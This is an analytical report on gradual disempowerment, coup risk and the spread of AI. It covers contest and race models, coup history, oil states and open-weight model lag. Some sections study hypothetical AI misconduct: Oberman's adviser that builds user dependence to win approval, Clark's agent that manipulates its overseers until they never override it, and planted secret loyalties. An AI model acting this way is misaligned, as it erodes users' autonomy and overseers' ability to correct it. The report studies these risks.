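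Drago and Laine's plan depends on a period when people and AI together outperform AI alone. In 2025 they thought this period would last at least a few years and that the right products could lengthen it. They relied partly on METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The period could therefore be shorter than they hoped, although METR's tests are mostly software tasks with clear goals, and work that needs local knowledge or judgement may take longer to automate.

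They admit that assisting workers is not a permanent solution. For the longer term, they imagine each person having AI agents that follow that person's values and earn an income for them. People would still own the agents and choose their goals. But under competition, an owner who reviewed every decision would earn less than one who let the agents act alone, so individuals would again be under pressure to delegate. The same pressure would apply to the AI advocates that Kulveit and colleagues hope for. Whether either kind of agent preserves human influence depends on whether people can still tell when it is serving them badly.

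Wide access to AI also doesn't guarantee that the AI will assist people rather than replace them. The company Drago and Laine describe starts with a tool that makes its best analysts more productive, and ends by removing the analysts because they slow the system down. This can happen without any change in who has access. The same model helps workers at one stage and replaces them at the next, and their employer decides when to switch. Drago has a commercial interest in AI that assists people, as he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

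Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, prefers targeted rules to a general effort to spread AI through the economy. He would require developers to let outside companies make deep changes to their models, so that customers could choose which company's version of a model's behaviour they wanted without anyone publishing the weights. This would give more people influence over how AI behaves, and it need not give strong AI to any additional competitor. He also doubts that the declining value of human labour would cause deaths on a huge scale.

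### Whether people would resist

These accounts all assume that people mostly go along with the change or try to profit from it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, rejects that assumption. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the loss of influence and leave out feedback that would slow it.

The missing feedback comes from people who see what is happening and organise against it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than their predecessors because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and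 regulating markets, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how AI is deployed and what people hear about it.

People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, a widespread expectation that AI will take over could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or halt its development. He calls this a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological singularity, when AI development itself makes a radical leap.

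Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They argue that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, and that governments with AI policing could shut down unrest before it had any effect. This argument is stronger for the later stages than the early ones, when strikes still hurt employers and soldiers can still refuse orders. So resistance has its best chance before people have lost much, but they may also feel the least need for it then. The machine-breakers were defending their livelihoods, whereas citizens of a rich democracy who live on dividends and state payments might see little to fight about.

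Jedlička's historical cases also give only limited reason to expect resistance to succeed. He acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may emerge stronger. His framework does not predict when resistance would win, and he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. The criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it gives little basis for estimating how likely it is.

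The criticism does show that people can limit delegation to AI without limiting access to it. A union can win a contract that keeps certain decisions with its members, and a parliament can require a human judge, even if everyone involved has strong AI. Jedlička expects these national differences to last, while Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Who is right depends largely on how much performance an organisation loses by keeping people in charge. If AI under human supervision does nearly as well as AI alone, a cautious country can stay competitive among many rivals, but if supervision makes it much slower or worse, each additional rival makes caution harder to sustain.

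## What simple models predict as more actors hold AI

Each additional rival may make caution harder, but we can't tell how much harder from the verbal argument alone. The model below is an illustration made for this report, not a published result. It uses a Tullock contest, a standard economic model in which rivals spend effort to win shares of a prize.

### Competing for a fixed prize

Suppose n equal actors hold AI, for example n firms that sell the same service. They compete for a prize worth V, such as the profit available in their market. Each firm chooses how much to delegate to AI, and every unit of delegation costs it c, for instance in reorganisation and in mistakes that nobody catches. A firm's share of the prize equals its share of all the delegation. If firm i delegates xᵢ and all firms together delegate X, firm i earns:

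Vxᵢ/X − cxᵢ

Delegating a little more raises the firm's winnings at the rate V(X − xᵢ)/X², and the firm keeps delegating until that rate falls to c. The firms are equal, so they settle on the same amount x, and X = nx. Substituting this into V(X − x)/X² = c gives x = V(n−1)/(cn²) for each firm and V(n−1)/(cn) in total. No firm can then gain by changing only its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

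With V and c both set to 1, total delegation is 0 for one firm, 0.5 for two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. A lone firm already has the whole prize, so it has no competitive reason to delegate. The second firm adds 0.5 to the total, more than the next eight combined. As more firms enter, each delegates less (0.25 with two firms, 0.09 with ten), but the total still rises because there are more of them. The total never goes above 1, because the firms would then be spending more than the prize is worth.

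The jump in spending when a second firm enters is even bigger if small advantages matter more. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), a paper on contest design, gives a contest formula with a parameter for how decisive effort is. When the parameter is 1, the formula matches the result above. When it is 2, two rivals together already spend as much as the prize is worth, and adding more rivals doesn't raise the total.

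### Adding a harm that everyone shares

In the model so far, each firm bears the cost of its own delegation, but the loss of human influence falls on everyone. If each unit of delegation also does harm h, shared equally among the n firms, the firm responsible bears only h/n of it. Each unit then costs that firm c + h/n, and total delegation becomes V(n−1)/(cn+h).

With V = 1, c = 0.1 and h = 1, the shared harm is ten times the private cost. Total delegation is 0 with one firm, 0.83 with two, 1.54 with three and 4.5 with ten. It keeps rising as AI spreads, and the third firm adds almost as much as the second. Without the harm, the total would be 5 for two firms, 6.67 for three and 9 for ten. Worry about the harm therefore cuts the total to a sixth for two firms but only halves it for ten, because each of the ten ignores nine tenths of the damage.

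The firms hurt themselves by delegating. Two firms still gain 0.08 between them, but three lose a combined 0.69, although they could have divided the prize without delegating. None of them gains by stopping alone, because it would give up its share of the prize and still suffer from the others' delegation.

The closest published model is in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, where N firms each decide what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. A firm saves money on every task it automates, though automation gets harder, at a rate k, as the firm does more of it. Laid-off workers spend less, which reduces the sales of all N firms. If each automated task cuts total sales by ℓ, the firm that automated it loses only ℓ/N. The firms therefore automate more than would maximise their joint profits, by ℓ(1−1/N)/k. This gap follows the same curve as the basic contest.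 It is zero for a monopolist, half its maximum with two firms, two thirds with three and nine tenths with ten.

But the monopolist in this model still automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay. Firms in a market with very many competitors then automate twice as much as a monopolist would. Because the monopolist automates even without competitors, the zero for a single holder in the contest model reflects only the absence of pressure from rivals. N counts the firms in one market, all of which can already use AI, so giving AI to people in other lines of work would not change N.

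### Who could seize power

Coup risk needs a separate rule. Suppose, as another simplification made here, that seizing power takes more than half of all AI capability, because the other holders would use theirs to resist. The table compares this rule with the two contests. The contests have different costs, so the delegation figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Equal holders of AI | Smallest group that could seize power | Delegation, basic contest | Delegation, shared harm |
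| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

A second equal holder of AI is enough to stop anyone from seizing power alone, but it also starts a contest between the holders. A third leads to more delegation to AI without increasing the number of holders who must conspire to seize power. But if one of the three collapses, the other two still balance each other.

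Equality matters as much as the number of holders. If three holders have 60, 30 and 10 percent of all capability, the largest can seize power alone, since the other two together have only 40 percent. This could happen even if all three ran the same open-weight model, as long as they had unequal amounts of hardware. A few strong rivals protect against a seizure better than many weak ones. Adding ten holders, each with a tenth of the smallest holder's capability, would reduce the leader's share only to about 55 percent. Tripling the smallest holder's capability would reduce it to half, which under the rule is just enough to prevent a seizure.

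The threshold of one half is a guess. If surprise let a holder seize power with anything above 20 percent of capability, preventing this would require five equal holders. The rule also assumes that holders are independent. If one developer has planted a secret loyalty in the systems of all three, they amount to one holder.

### What the contest leaves out

The basic contest assumes a fixed prize, V, but stronger AI may make leading a market or an arms race more valuable. Total delegation rises in proportion to V. With two firms, doubling the prize raises the total from 0.5 to 1, the same level it would approach if the number of rivals grew without limit at the old prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) describes a different contest, where costs rise faster than effort and a larger prize also raises the fraction of its value that rivals spend. So delegation could grow quickly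 even if the number of holders stayed the same. But if delegation itself makes the prize bigger, people get something in return for the influence they lose.

Unequal actors delegate less than equal ones. Two firms delegate a total of V divided by the sum of their costs per unit. If one firm has poor AI and pays 3 per unit while its rival pays 1, the total is 0.25, down from 0.5 when both pay 1. A third firm that pays 2 or more would not join a contest between two firms that pay 1, because its first unit would cost at least as much as it won. Its AI would still help prevent a coup. This is the most hopeful case in the model, because an actor that holds AI for protection without competing for the prize adds no delegation.

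*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, reports that participants who were behind in a race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Weak holders might therefore take more chances with AI instead of staying out.

The contest model also leaves out agreements between firms. If one of three equal firms stops delegating in the basic version, the other two raise their delegation from 0.22 to 0.25 each, and the total falls from 0.67 to 0.5. If one of ten stops, the total falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. So restraint by a single holder achieves less the more widely AI has spread. A binding agreement among all the firms would avoid the waste, but in the layoff model no voluntary deal is self-enforcing, because each firm does better by automating no matter what the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each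 automated task, equal to the sales other firms lose because of it.

Rivals who meet repeatedly might cooperate, because each can respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to maximum speed. When the danger of disaster is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium permanently slows two firms that are level in the race. The paper considers only strategies that respond to the current state of the race, so firms cannot punish each other simply for breaking a promise. It models sudden disasters, but its result is also discouraging for gradual disempowerment, where each step may seem to carry little danger.

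A longer contest need not reduce spending either. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that rivals who fight over several rounds always spend less than the prize is worth, but the upper limit on their spending approaches the prize's full value as the minimum number of rounds increases.

### Races between developers

In most published models, the actors counted are organisations that build AI, so the results apply more to spreading the ability to train AI than to spreading its use. The harm in these models is usually a disaster caused by haste.

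*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an early example. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A number e measures how much teams dislike losing to each other. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

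If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning, while the added risk matters to it only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful as the number of teams grows. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. With µ and e both 1, it is one half for two teams, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten, as in the basic contest.

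If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race more dangerous when capability matters little and less dangerous when it matters a lot. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, the model gives a 56% chance of disaster for two teams and 72% for five. With µ at 5, the chance is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

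Armstrong and colleagues also found that telling teams their capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and µ and e set to 1, it raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds. In this model, the disclosure of internal capabilities that Forethought recommends would encourage rivals to cut corners.

In a more recent model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect the outcome to be bad for them. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a disaster would hit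 a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a race between laboratories, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his starting scenario, three laboratories get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two laboratories, the period lasts almost 28 months and the chance falls to 53%. With four, it lasts less than 15 months and the chance rises to 81%. Adding a fifth changes nothing, because the laboratories are already putting all the compute they can into research. If the three followed a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. Because the 75% is an assumption, these numbers illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

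The effect of extra laboratories depends on whether each one adds to the total danger. The main version of Gan's model divides a fixed amount of danger among them. If each new laboratory instead brings its own danger, the incentive to hurry can fall once there are more than three laboratories. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

The models differ on how rivals respond when one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one developer convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each developer keeps if it loses. When they do slow down, they match only part of the first developer's slowdown.

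Gan also gives an argument for one kind of sharing. If every laboratory published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its work added. The laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that releases are delayed in practice, that laboratories keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Even perfect sharing would end only the race to build AI. Firms with identical models could still compete over how much to delegate to them, the contest described at the start of this section.

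### Losing control without a rival

In the models of two 2026 papers, humans lose control even without competition. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman models one person and one AI adviser that can only talk. The main variable is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. This share grows with use, as when a driver stops checking an assistant's directions and a year later can't find the way alone.

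The adviser's reward is the person's approval, and people who already rely on it approve more readily. In each round it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds dependence. Building dependence lowers approval now but raises it later, so it increases total approval only if the relationship lasts long enough. In Oberman's example, wiping the adviser's memory and resetting the person's reliance every 15 rounds removes the incentive, but with resets every 16 rounds, the adviser's best strategy includes building dependence. If reliance never fades and is never reset, under his formulas the adviser keeps building dependence until the person follows it about 47% of the time.

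Checking the adviser's influence once, before release, does not help, because the conversation changes that influence. An enforced cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Neither a cap nor a reset undoes decisions the adviser has already steered. The model leaves out changes in what the person wants and the loss of skills through disuse.

Oberman's example does not include competing advisers, but they can be roughly added. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, and benefits from building dependence only if that figure is above about 91%. If the person has a 5% chance of switching to a competitor each round, the effective figure drops to about 90%, and the adviser no longer has an incentive to build dependence. A choice of advisers could therefore protect people, unless dependence also makes them less likely to switch.

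*The Veto Variable* (2026), by Clark, considers a single AI agent whose goal is human welfare. The agent has no reason to harm the population, because that would defeat its goal. But the operators and regulators who can override it might do so for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as legal liability, so it could serve its goal better by influencing them until they never override it. Humans would keep formal authority but be unable to exercise it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future, although Clark's agent has no competitor and its goal is not mistaken.

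Clark's argument depends on only a few people holding the override. Manipulating them reduces their welfare, but if the agent's goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, a loss to a few people barely lowers it. Under his assumptions, that loss deters the agent only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of its goal that manipulation would recover. If manipulation would recover 1% of the goal, a country of 100 million people would need a million overseers.

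The conclusion fails if the agent expects overseers to catch its mistakes, since it then has a reason to keep them independent. It also fails if, under the agent's goal, every citizen loses by being governed without real control. Clark does not model several agents at once, but in his model, spreading the power to override AI reduces the danger. Unlike spreading AI itself, this need not add a competitor.

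## What the history of coups and of bargaining power shows

In most past coups, the plotters started with a small part of the armed forces, and the outcome depended on what the rest did in the first hours or days. The contest model instead treated a coup as a battle that the stronger side wins, and assumed that seizing power takes more than half of all AI capability.

### Joining the likely winner

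In *Seizing Power*, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. He rejects both the view that the stronger side wins and the view that the more popular side does. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, roughly half of which failed.

If one unit commander prefers the government and another prefers the rebels, but both fear a fight between their units more than anything else, each commander's choice depends on what he expects the other to do. Once both back the same side, neither gains by switching alone. Many of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with which side they took.

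This explains why plotters seize radio and television stations. If they can convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded, those officers will join it and make it succeed. It also explains why coups led by senior generals succeed more often, since generals can more easily persuade the rest of the army that the outcome is settled. In the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters. The plotters then called off their attack on the parliament.

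Singh also concludes that civilians hardly matter during a coup unless they can influence officers. If so, public access to AI would do little once a military coup had begun. The historian Danny Orbach disputes Singh's conclusion in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). He notes that rebels in Turkey captured a major television station in 2016, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach also thinks Singh underrates ideology. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944 lost their support once it was known that he was alive, because both sides believed that soldiers would not turn against him.

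Political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises a different problem in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Plotters may find it easier to make a convincing broadcast when the army already considers the government illegitimate, in which case the broadcast is not the real cause. The Turkish rebels failed partly because they could not make their victory look certain, so these objections limit Singh's account but do not refute it.

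Singh's account makes two of Forethought's scenarios more worrying. In one, officers hack the army's shared AI adviser to influence commanders, as plotters used to do with a radio station, except that each commander receives the message as private advice. In the other, robots obey one person without waiting to see which side is winning, which would remove the hesitation that has stopped many coups.

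Singh counts only coup attempts that involve soldiers, police or other security forces, as Anderson (2016) explains in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. We can therefore learn little from his data about elected leaders who use AI to remove the limits on their power by legal means.

### Splitting the armed forces

Rulers have long tried to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means dividing armed force among units that can check each other. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied this in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. He counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, half of them successful. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power there, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq, and both were still ruling when Quinlivan wrote.

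Each of the three regimes built a second army alongside the regular one. Quinlivan argues that such a force can be much smaller than the regular army and need not be able to win a civil war, but it must be close enough to fight disloyal troops in the capital, with comparable weapons and its own line of command to the ruler. Saudi Arabia put its regular army in military cities near the borders and stationed large National Guard units between that army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard had only about one brigade when the war with Iran began, and while that brigade was fighting at the front, the regime sent one of the brigade's units home to protect the government.

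All three regimes had survived when Quinlivan chose them, so his study cannot show how often counterbalancing fails. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, made a broader comparison. She built a dataset of state security forces from 1960 to 2010, using more than 1,200 sources for the first 65 countries. She combined such data with case studies of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed.

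De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed when a ruler has counterbalanced the army with a rival force. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so they may find it harder to plot together. Another is that the rival force may resist because it expects the new rulers to demote or disband it. The cases mostly support the second reason. It also fits Singh's account, since a force that is certain to fight back gives undecided officers reason to doubt that the plotters will win.

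But counterbalancing did not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year, possibly because soldiers resent losing money and status. De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule out that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that her later book found that new militias and intelligence services increased the risk of an attempt in the next year, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Individual cases can still differ from this pattern. Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah lost power in a coup after creating a presidential guard.

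The book also finds that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when an armed rival force exists. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup in 1965 that became a civil war. Powell (2017) expects the danger of civil conflict to depend on how threatened the ruler feels, because a ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send loyal troops away from the capital to fight rebels. Quinlivan writes that organising an army around preventing coups also makes a state weaker against foreign enemies.

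Researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing makes rulers safer overall. Powell lists several studies that found it effective. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, reports that counterbalancing ends runs of repeated coups and keeps rulers in office longer, but that the general risk of a coup remains high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that what works depends on whether the plotters are elite or lower-ranking officers.

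Success rates are also hard to interpret because plotters choose when to act. In the theoretical model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution, so about half of all coups succeed however well governments protect themselves. Better protection should then lead to fewer attempts. De Bruin instead found more failures and no fewer attempts, which suggests that plotters often underestimate how hard the rival force will fight. If AI forecasts helped plotters judge their chances better, protective measures might deter more coups, but the coups that still happened could be more dangerous.

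### Divided armies and divided AI

Counterbalancing supports one part of the case for spreading AI, that a fairly small independent force can defeat a plot if it is in the right place and its members would lose from the plot's success. This favours having a few separate holders of military AI over a single one, which is consistent with Forethought's proposals to split control of autonomous weapons among officers and to buy from more than one developer.

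Research on counterbalancing is much weaker evidence about giving AI to the public. The forces that stopped coups had armoured vehicles and orders to protect the government, which a million citizens with a strong AI model would lack. They might expose a plot or organise a protest, but the research did not test those activities.

Rulers choose the members of a rival force for loyalty to themselves, often from their own family, tribe or religious group. Quinlivan's three countries were a monarchy and two dictatorships, and their second armies protected the rulers from officers but did not protect citizens from the rulers. A president who created an AI unit loyal only to him would be counterbalancing in the same sense. The evidence therefore applies best to a coup by generals or by a company. To stop a coup by the head of state, the rival force would have to answer to someone he cannot dismiss,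 such as a court or a legislature.

Soldiers' reason for resisting a coup may not apply to machines either. Members of a presidential guard fight because they expect to lose their jobs or worse under a new regime. An AI system has no such stake unless its developers give it one. Buying robots from a second company therefore helps only if the people who control them would lose from the coup and can give orders in time.

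The side effects could carry over more easily. Officers who see AI units replacing them may attempt a coup while they still can, so the years in which an army automates could be especially dangerous, even if the automated army is safer. A failed coup might also be bloodier, because commanders of robots would have less reason to hold back. Singh's interviews suggest that officers avoid fighting partly because they don't want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause, though just under half of coup attempts still cause deaths (De Bruin 2019, *Will there be blood?*).

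### Why rulers needed people

Quinlivan's study also includes a calculation that explains why even brutal rulers had to bargain. An orderly country such as the United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, and a government suppressing an uprising may need 20. Saddam's own tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population. If all its men aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have provided about 0.14 per 1,000 people. Asad's religious minority in Syria, the Alawites, made up 12% of the population and could have provided 13.7. Saddam therefore had to win over other tribes, and from the early 1980s he specifically recruited from some of them for the Republican Guard. A ruler with robot police would not need to win over other groups to staff the security forces.

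David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, applies the same reasoning to whole populations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best recipe for growth. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that competition between states spread liberal democracy from around the Industrial Revolution, because countries with educated, free citizens produced more, did more research and had stronger armies. On this view, once AI does that work, a government could deny people schooling and votes without falling behind its rivals.

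Duvenaud agreed and went further, saying that countries that let people participate would probably be at a disadvantage. He expects citizens without jobs to have plenty of time and to depend on state payments, so the main way for any group to get richer would be to campaign for a larger share. This would make politics more unstable, and governments that sidelined their citizens would avoid that instability.

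The claim that competition between states rewards better rulers is harder to support than the claim that rulers treat people better when they depend on them. The Soviet Union educated its population and became a military superpower without holding free elections, so competition seems to have rewarded schooling more reliably than democracy. A narrower form of Duvenaud's argument still holds, since a state that no longer needs skilled workers has less reason to educate people. But the Soviet example makes the loss of competition a weaker explanation for why people might lose the vote.

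Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence, during which much of the army is automated and people lose touch with the institutions of the state, followed by a coup or some other sudden takeover. If he is right, measures that prevent coups now but speed up automation would not be enough, because that automation would make later coups easier.

### Governments that live on oil

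Oil-funded states, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to a future AI-funded government, provide a partial test of the claim about dependence. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, both inside and outside the Middle East. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports and other commodities did not. Ross found some support for the ideas that such governments use low taxes and patronage to quiet demands for democracy and that they spend oil revenue on stronger security forces.

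Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil differ in other ways. The Gulf monarchies, for example, were not democracies before they found oil. A country that fails to build other industries will also look more dependent on oil, even if oil did not cause the failure. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. In many versions of the analysis, resources seemed to help democracy.

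Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in who received the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and began to collect far more of that profit. When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect to differ before and after that change, Haber and Menaldo's data showed that oil hindered democracy in the later decades.

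That reply is persuasive because the theory is about government income, which oil production before nationalisation measures badly. However, it leaves only a few decades of evidence, from a period when many autocracies became democracies but oil-rich ones were less likely to. So there is better evidence that oil helps existing autocracies survive than that it can destroy an established democracy. Norway was a democracy when it discovered large oil fields in 1969 and still is.

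The comparison with oil may understate AI's effect, because an oil-rich ruler still needs people to run the ministries and police the streets, and AI might replace them too. But it may overstate the effect in old democracies with strong courts, which are among the richest early users of AI and resemble Norway more than a new state with one source of income. If AI companies earn most of the profits, governments will still have to tax them to get the money, so those companies, rather than ordinary workers, could gain the bargaining power.

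The oil evidence concerns what happens when a government gets its income without depending on its people. It does not compare cases where more or fewer people have the technology, so it cannot show whether wide access speeds disempowerment.

### Soldiers and the vote

Mass armies provide another test, because they made governments depend on ordinary men for defence. Sweden introduced universal conscription in 1901. Campaigners argued that a man who had to carry a gun should have a vote, and by 1909 parliament had given most men the vote. Britain began conscription in 1916, when about four in ten adult men could not vote. Two years later it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to servicemen from 19. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

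Serving the state could strengthen a group's demand for the vote, but it did not guarantee success, and some groups won the vote through other kinds of pressure. Prussia made military service compulsory in 1814, but until 1918 its elections gave more weight to the votes of people who paid more tax. Britain's 1918 law gave women the vote only if they were over 30, which left out many of the younger women who had worked in the weapons factories. New Zealand let women vote in 1893 without requiring them to fight.

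The later decline of mass armies is closer to the situation Duvenaud describes. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that weapons that could strike precisely from a distance later made such armies less useful. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from anyone as a result.

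So people can keep a right after the reason for granting it has weakened. But those citizens were still workers and taxpayers, and their governments lost only one of several reasons to listen to them. Duvenaud is concerned with a state that doesn't need its people for any of these things, a position no large country has been in.

### Direction without speed or size

These cases support the direction of both arguments. Independent armed forces make a coup less likely to succeed, and a government that can do without its people's taxes seems to have less reason to share power with them. But the cases can't be used to estimate how fast or how far AI would push in either direction. De Bruin's results come from human soldiers, who could be persuaded, frightened or loyal to their comrades, so there is no basis for applying the size of the effect she found to robots.

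The speeds of these past changes vary too much to support a forecast. Prussia introduced compulsory military service a century before an equal vote. Oil-rich governments gained a new source of income within a few years in the 1970s, but the political effects took decades to show up in the statistics, and researchers still dispute them. AI could replace workers and soldiers faster than any of these changes, or slowly enough for unions, courts and voters to secure protections first. Which happens depends on how widely people can use strong AI today and how much they are already handing over to it, and researchers can measure both directly.

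## Who has had access to the strongest models in 2025 and 2026

Through 2025 and early 2026, almost anyone who could pay had access to the strongest AI models that companies had released. Since April 2026, leading developers have limited some abilities, mainly in hacking and biology, to approved users. Rivals usually match a released model within weeks or months. The hardware needed to run many copies is in fewer hands than it was in early 2024.

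### How long a lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and early July 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

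The index tracks models, so a company that replaces its own leading model may add to the count. In Epoch AI's data from that summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an uncertainty range of more than ten points on each score. At least two companies were therefore level, as Davidson wants for his proposal that separate laboratories audit each other's models, but both are American. Epoch AI reports that US developers have made every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

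### How far behind open-weight models are

If every company cut off its hosted service, the public would still have open-weight models. The lag between these and the best closed models is a rough measure of how much the public could lose. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, or 7 points on its index, in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also estimated the lag, first in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and then, for hacking ability, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

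| Published | What researchers compared | Open-weight lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General index (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| December 2025 | General ability, from outside data (AISI) | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | General index since January (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking, two models (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
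| October 2026 | Hacking index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

These tests differ too much to show that open-weight models are falling behind. Their lag grew only from three months to four on the one measure that Epoch AI repeated. AISI found that their lag in hacking had shrunk from a range of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The lag can also be longer than average at times. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months earlier. People with only a home computer are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card take up to a year to match the leading models.

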